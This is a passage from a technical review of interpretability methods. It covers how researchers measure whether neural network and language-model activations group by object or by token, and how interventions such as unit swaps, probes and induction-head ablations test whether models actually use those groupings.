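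To rule out a match that exists only in the fitted directions, Chawla and colleagues estimated one rotation from paired activations in all layers and tested it on new games. They gave the network an ordinary game, rotated its activations at one layer, and checked whether it predicted the corresponding Iago moves. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is equivalent to uniform guessing. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9. Rotating at any one of the first seven layers raised it to nearly 1. At the eighth and last layer, the rotation worked at the start of a game but became less effective as the game went on. By that layer, the network had already done its computation in the ordinary vocabulary, and a rotation could only change the output.

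So representations can share structure even when their cosine similarity is low, but that does not mean they are grouped by object. Without the rotation, the same board state lies in different directions under the two vocabularies, so a later layer that reads it along the direction for one vocabulary would not detect it under the other. The researchers also trained each network only once, so it is unclear how often training produces such a close match.

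### Meaning and spelling in one activation

An activation for a word can encode both its meaning and its spelling, and cosine similarity over the whole vector mixes the two. Using object labels to choose units or directions can separate them, but it biases the comparison towards objects from the start. Another option is to choose the units or directions using the network's own weights.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that copy earlier text. (A head is one of the attention computations that run in parallel within a layer.) They repeated a sequence of random tokens that ended in a multi-token word, such as "waxwing", which Llama-2 divides into "w", "ax" and "wing". They then replaced the tokens in the first copy with different ones, so the model could no longer find the word there, and restored the output of one head at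 a time, just before the word would begin in the second copy.

A head that raises the probability of the next token may only be copying that token. A head that raises the probability of the token after that is probably carrying information about the whole word. The researchers use "token induction heads" for heads that copy single tokens and "concept induction heads" for heads that copy words. Few heads scored among the highest on both tests. Disabling concept heads reduced accuracy at translation and at finding synonyms, but not at exact copying. Disabling token heads made models fail at copying nonsense and sometimes paraphrase sentences they should have repeated exactly.

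Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used these heads to separate the two kinds of information in Llama-2-7B. Each head has a value matrix V and an output matrix O, and their product determines what the head can pass on from an activation. The researchers added up these products for the 80 highest-scoring concept heads:

L = sum of O × V over the chosen heads

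Multiplying an activation by L keeps mainly the information that concept heads would copy. A second matrix, built the same way from the top token heads, keeps mainly information about spelling.

Feucht and colleagues tested the matrices with analogies. If the activations represent meaning consistently, "Athens" − "Greece" + "China" should be closest to "Beijing". Accuracy was 47% with the original activations and 80% with the concept matrix. The token matrix worked better for changes in a word's form, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing". Plural nouns worked with either matrix, but verb endings, as in "search" and "searches", worked only with the token matrix. They suggest that a plural noun differs in meaning from its singular, whereas the verb ending mostly marks agreement with the subject.

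As a control, they used the sum of the products for all heads in the model. The selected heads did better than this control on most tasks, but not on turning adjectives into adverbs, comparatives or superlatives. Keeping only the 256 strongest of the 4,096 dimensions in the selected heads' matrix did not reduce accuracy in the tasks they tested.

Analogies test whether differences between words are consistent, not whether two names for one object are close together. But the same matrices could be used to compare same-object and same-token pairs. If names such as "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" were similar after multiplication by the concept matrix, and repeated uses of "Georgia" were similar after multiplication by the token matrix, the same activations would support both groupings. The cosine over the whole vector would then show only which grouping accounts for more of the vector.

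### Choosing a measure

Conflicting results often mean that the measures answer different questions. In the table, "average cosine" refers to the comparison of same-object and same-token pairs over the whole activation, usually summarised by Cohen's d:

| Question | Measure | When average cosine can miss the answer | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the object affect similarity more than the token? | Average cosine | – | Untrained network |
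| Are activations nearest to their own object's centre? | Purity scores | Some objects overlap although the average gap is large | Random vectors after the same processing |
| Can a simple classifier read the object? | Linear probe | The object is a small part of the activation | Token alone, averaged embeddings, untrained network |
| Does the same information work for new variants or hidden tiles? | Linear probe tested on activations of another kind | Other differences hide a direction that both kinds share | Probe trained on that kind |
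| Do two tokens belong to the same object, even an unfamiliar one? | Quadratic pair probe | The objects look alike, or token information dominates | Always answering "different"; pairs matched on distance |
| How much comes from the token, the object and their combination? | Variance decomposition | The object affects some tokens more than others | Split-half estimates |
| Is the structure the same under another vocabulary? | Procrustes alignment | The directions differ by a rotation | Random directions after alignment |
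| Does one activation support both groupings? | Concept and token matrices | One kind of information hides the other | Sum over all heads |

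## Testing whether the model uses what the clusters show

Even careful measurements of clustering by object do not show whether later layers use that grouping. Activations can cluster strongly by a property that has no effect on the output, and may barely cluster by one that determines the output. To test whether the model uses a property, researchers perform *interventions*, in which they edit activations during processing and observe how the output changes.

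### Equally useful features can take up unequal space

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features from a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were ones. Each feature had its own output, and knowing one feature didn't help predict the other.

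In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the networks learned both an easy feature and a hard one perfectly, as tests on new inputs confirmed. The two features have the same role in the last layer before the outputs, since each output is a weighted sum of that layer's units. But the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the layer's variance, and the hard one for about 5%.

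A plot of the two directions with the most variance shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance. Someone who saw only the plot would conclude that the network ignored the hard feature.

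The gap has two main causes. The networks learn the easy feature first, and training them on the hard feature first narrows the gap. The networks can also compute the hard feature in several ways, so its variance is divided among several patterns. The gap vanished when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs. Neither cause is related to how much the outputs depend on each feature.

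On the boards, token identity resembles the easy feature, because a visible tile's embedding already contains it, while the object resembles the hard feature, because the network has to combine several tiles to identify it. Activations could therefore cluster by token at a stage where the network relies just as much on the object.

The analogy is loose, because the bias varies with the architecture and with the place in the network. In transformers that classified strings of brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, the part that reads the input, but the type of the first bracket explained the most just before the output. In another task, features with more possible answers took up more variance near the output. A board network must choose between tokens at its output but never has to name an object, so strong grouping by token at the last stage is unsurprising.

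Lampinen and colleagues also compared whole networks by the similarities between their activations. By this measure, some networks were more similar to networks that computed entirely different features than to networks that computed the same features. The results were much the same with cosine distance as with Euclidean distance, so using cosine similarity doesn't avoid the problem.

### The same clusters in three different networks

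Suppose an activation has two units. The first is 4 or −4 depending on the token, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the object. The token then accounts for 16/17 of the variance, or 94%. Pairs with the same token but different objects have a cosine of (16 − 1)/17, or 0.88, and pairs with the same object but different tokens have a cosine of −0.88.

Now suppose that the network's output is a weighted sum of the two units. Reversing a unit means changing its sign, for example from 4 to −4:

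| Network | Weight on token unit | Weight on object unit | Change in output from reversing the token unit | Change in output from reversing the object unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both | 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Uses only the object | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Uses only the token | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

All three networks have identical activations, so every measure of clustering gives the same result for each of them, and only the edits distinguish them. In the first network, the edit to the object unit is a quarter the size of the edit to the token unit (2 versus 8) but changes the output just as much.

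Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained network. They took the difference between the activations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of it. This could reverse the network's answer about either feature for every input, and only extremely large edits affected its answers about the other feature. The hard feature needed much smaller edits than the easy one.

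Giving every direction equal weight, regardless of its variance, doesn't solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that the network's two outputs can depend on only two directions in the layer before them, so all the others are irrelevant to its behaviour.

### Swapping one object for another

Ferry and colleagues used interventions to test whether their board networks rely on information about objects. Each experiment had five steps:

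1. Make two boards with the same layout, one with object A and one with object B. Hide a single tile, at the same place in both objects.
2. Run both boards through the network and record the hidden tile's activation at one stage.
3. Train a linear probe to tell tiles of A from tiles of B, and rank the 64 units by the size of their weights in the probe.
4. Run the boards again, stop at the chosen stage, and exchange the values of the top-ranked units between the two activations.
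5. Let the network finish, and check whether it now fills in A's hidden tile with the token that belongs in B.

The fifth step is a stricter test than checking for errors, because damaging almost any important part of an activation can make the network wrong but is unlikely to make it produce the token that B has at that place.

After the last attention update, a hidden tile's answer depends only on its own activation and its position on the board, which is the same for both hidden tiles. Exchanging all 64 units at this point must therefore exchange the answers, whatever the units represent. The informative result is how few units are enough to exchange the answers, compared with units chosen at random.

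Ferry and colleagues show two cases in detail, both from the MLP input in the last layer, just after the last attention update. Exchanging the 10 to 20 units that best distinguished objects was enough to change the answer to B's token, compared with an average of about 40 units when they were chosen at random. Exchanging the units that revealed the most about token identity had a much weaker effect. At this point in the network, the units that distinguish objects therefore matter more for the answer than those that distinguish tokens.

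To cover more cases, the researchers plotted the probability of B's token against the number of units exchanged, once for the chosen units and once for random ones. The area between the two curves gives a single score for each experiment, which is positive when the chosen units have the larger effect.

### Was the answer itself part of the swap?

The hidden tile's activation on board B may already encode the correct token for that tile. If some of the swapped units encode that token, the swap would change the output even if the network did not use information about the object.

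Ferry and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, but copied the chosen units from the average activations of many tiles in object B instead of from the matching hidden tile. This average doesn't come from any one place in B, so it can't contain the answer for a particular place. The effects were slightly smaller, but the pattern was the same.

This control gives stronger evidence than the original swap because, to produce the right token, the network has to combine the object from the average with the place from the hidden tile's remaining units. However, the average still reflects B's mixture of tokens. If tile 3 fills four of B's nine places, the average may favour tile 3. Testing only places with a token that is rare in B would remove this advantage.

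The researchers also swapped token information directly. This had little effect around the last attention update and became critical only after the last MLP.

### Early edits and repairs

Editing one tile had the strongest effect at the attention update and the MLP input of the last layer. Tiles also group by object at earlier stages, but the same edits had less effect there.

One explanation is that the network restores the information that the edit replaced. The edit changes only one of object A's nine tiles, so later attention sublayers can recover that information from the other eight. Ferry and colleagues call this self-healing.

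Editing all the object's tiles at once considerably increased the effect at earlier stages, which suggests that the network does use the early object information. After the last attention sublayer, editing the other tiles made no difference, because tiles can affect each other only through attention.

The random baseline is essential for these larger edits because exchanging every unit of every object tile at an early stage would be equivalent to putting object B on the board. Any network that can do the task would then output the answer for B.

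### Edits along a single direction

A network can spread information about an object across many units. If the direction that separates A from B is spread evenly over 16 units, exchanging one unit transfers only a small part of the difference, but a single edit along the direction transfers all of it.

Ferry and colleagues looked for such directions by training a classifier to separate tiles of A from tiles of B and using its weights as the first direction. They removed this direction from the activations, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until they had a full set of 64 directions. They then swapped the activations' coordinates along these directions instead of the values of single units.

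When the answer could be changed at all, exchanging one coordinate was usually enough to give B's token a probability of at least 0.5. Editing individual units required changing 18 on average.

### Edits to visible tiles

The clustering results come from visible tiles, but the single-tile swaps edit hidden ones. A probe trained on visible tiles also identifies the object from hidden tiles, which connects the two. Ferry and colleagues got more direct evidence by editing the visible tiles on boards with composite objects.

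On these boards, one of the four component objects was completely hidden. The researchers used single-direction edits to change the component identity of the visible tiles, and confirmed with a probe that token identity was still intact. The network then failed to form its usual representation of the composite in the hidden tiles at the next stage. In a second experiment, they replaced each visible tile's activation with the average for its component object, which removes most of the information about individual tokens. The network still represented the right composite, but not when the averages came from the wrong components.

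The network therefore builds the composite from the component objects, so it uses the grouping itself. However, these experiments measured the accuracy of a probe at a later stage, not the network's final token predictions.

Probes could also read the composite in the hidden tiles at stages where the network no longer appeared to use it. Editing the composite changed the network's answers at the second attention update but had little or no effect at these later stages.

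### Where edits and clusters agree

| Stage | Grouping of visible tiles | Effect of editing the object |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attention updates | By object | Weaker for one tile, stronger for all tiles at once |
| Last attention update | By object, clearly | Among the strongest |
| MLP input of the last layer | By object, less strongly than in the updates | Among the strongest |
| Output of the last layer | By token | Weaker |

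Single-tile edits work best at largely the same stages where tiles cluster most clearly by object. The exception is the MLP input of the last layer, where the rest of the running sum makes the object less prominent in the cosine similarities. Clustering therefore understates the object's role there, as expected from the variance argument.

The edits also distinguish between stages that give similar probe results. A probe can still decode the object from the output of the last layer, but editing the object's representation there affects the answer much less than editing it at earlier stages.

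### What interventions can miss

Lampinen and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that researchers usually choose what to edit with tools such as regression, clustering or principal components. If these tools overlook a feature because its variance is low, no one will test it. The board experiments avoid part of this problem because the researchers knew which objects had generated the data, but they could still have missed other things the network computes.

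The second limit is that a strong edit can overwhelm other contributions to the answer. Suppose a network identifies the pattern in one set of units and copies likely neighbours in another, and either set can determine the output. A large enough change to the first set will decide the answer, even though the second also contributes in normal operation. The swap experiments therefore show that changing the object information is enough to change the answer, but not that the network fills in tiles only by using that information.

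In an extreme case, a system can make systematic use of information that no simple probe or cluster plot would reveal, which leaves nothing visible to edit. The 2025 paper gives the example of homomorphic encryption, a method of computing with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. This method is too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason neural networks tend to have more readable representations.

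### Graphs described in a prompt

Whether language models use what their clusters show is less settled. The clearest dispute is about tokens that get their new role entirely from the prompt.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 by 4 grid. They generated a long sequence by moving at random from each word to one of its neighbours. Llama-3.1-8B received only this sequence and had to predict a valid next word. The sequence gives each word a location without changing its token identity. They tested whether the model's representations of neighbouring words become similar, whatever the words normally mean.

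The researchers averaged each word's recent activations and calculated the *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

energy = sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs of neighbours

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i. For three words in a chain, with one-dimensional activations 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If the activations are 0, 2 and 1, it rises to 4 + 1 = 5. The energy is zero if all words have the same activation, so a low value is informative only if the words' activations remain distinct.

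As the sequence grew longer, the energy fell, and a plot of the two main directions at layer 26 came to resemble the grid. Soon after the energy reached its minimum, the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Park and colleagues concluded that the reorganisation lets the model do the task.

They also ran a preliminary intervention, in which they moved the last word's activation to another word's location along the main directions. They then checked whether the most likely next word was a neighbour of the new location:

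| Edit | Grid | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions | 57% | 61% |
| Three directions | 68% | 77% |
| No edit | 17% | 20% |
| Random vector | 16% | 17% |

The directions clearly influence the prediction, but Park and colleagues say they have only some causal role and don't provide a full explanation. The edit may also make the model treat one word as another. The model could then recall which words had followed that other word, without using a map of the grid.

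Another of their experiments illustrates the variance problem. They arranged the days of the week in a ring in scrambled order. The two main directions still showed the normal order of the week, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the new order well.

### A simpler explanation for the grid

The post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) argues that the model can predict a valid next word without using the grid. It can look up earlier occurrences of the current word and predict a word that followed one of them. Any such word is valid because consecutive words in the sequence are always neighbours on the grid. Previous-token attention heads add information about the preceding word to each position, and induction heads use it to find which words followed the current word earlier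 in the sequence.

In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the grid remained visible in the plot. Disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy to about 0.30 and disrupted the grid. Disabling 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85.

The grid alone therefore does not ensure good predictions. It may be a by-product of previous-token heads, which mix each word with one of its neighbours. In a simulation, 16 random vectors formed a clear grid after the average of each vector's neighbours was added to it. Shared neighbours could have the same effect on the boards.

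The grid may still contribute to the predictions, because disabling previous-token heads damages both. The simulation also simplifies what attention heads do and doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only late in the sequence, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry*, gave language models sequences that mixed two graphs. At intermediate mixtures, the activations represented both graphs at once, in perpendicular sets of directions. Transferring late-layer activations from one prompt to another transferred almost all of the preference for a graph. Adding a vector for the difference between the graphs also moved the predictions as intended, but control vectors of the same length or from shuffled labels did not. They conclude that the models infer the graph and copy earlier transitions in parallel.

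### Present but largely unused

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2 13B can use the graph for anything beyond continuing the sequence. The paper calls a representation *inert* in a given context if it can be decoded but plays no causal role in the response.

The first experiment changed only the format of the prompt. The models reliably predicted a valid next word when the sequence was at the start of their own response, but did poorly when it was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The activations matched the graph about equally well in both formats, so the measures of geometry did not reflect the difference in performance.

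The second experiment required models to use the graph in a new way. After the sequence, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was generally low and reached only about 40% on the 4 by 4 grid. For a rule that moved one step, guessing any neighbour seen in the sequence would score 33%. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75% on the same grid, so these models could learn the rule.

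Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert, but they infer this from the models' failures, without editing any activations. They also found that words in the examples matched the graph less closely than the same words in the sequence. The models may therefore fail partly because the representation is poor where they have to use it, rather than because they don't use an intact one.

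These results are compatible with those of Park and colleagues, because a model can use a structure in one task and not in another. If an edit changes the next word in a random walk, the structure plays a role in continuing that walk, but the model may still be unable to apply it to a new rule. The swap experiments on the boards have the same limit, since they test only the task the networks were trained on.

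Solved demonstrations can reduce this failure. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen3 models up to 32 solved demonstrations before the final question. Each demonstration had its own random walk and its own assignment of words to locations, so the models couldn't copy the answer. The models' accuracy rose on all five graphs tested, but the Dirichlet energy and the accuracy of probes for the graph stayed almost the same.

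The researchers then removed the directions that encoded the graph, retraining the probe and repeating the removal to catch any information that remained. They compared the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. Removing the graph caused more extra damage with demonstrations than without them, so the models relied on the graph more when they had demonstrations. The comparison with random directions controls for general damage to the activations, but not for removing other information relevant to the task.

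The graph representation had also moved to new directions, since probes trained on activations recorded with demonstrations failed to read the graph from activations recorded without them. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the new directions make it easier for later layers to use the graph. Dirichlet energy can't detect such a move, because it depends only on the distances between activations. Cosine similarity has the same limitation when all the activations rotate together, so Cohen's d could stay the same while the model's use of the grouping changed.
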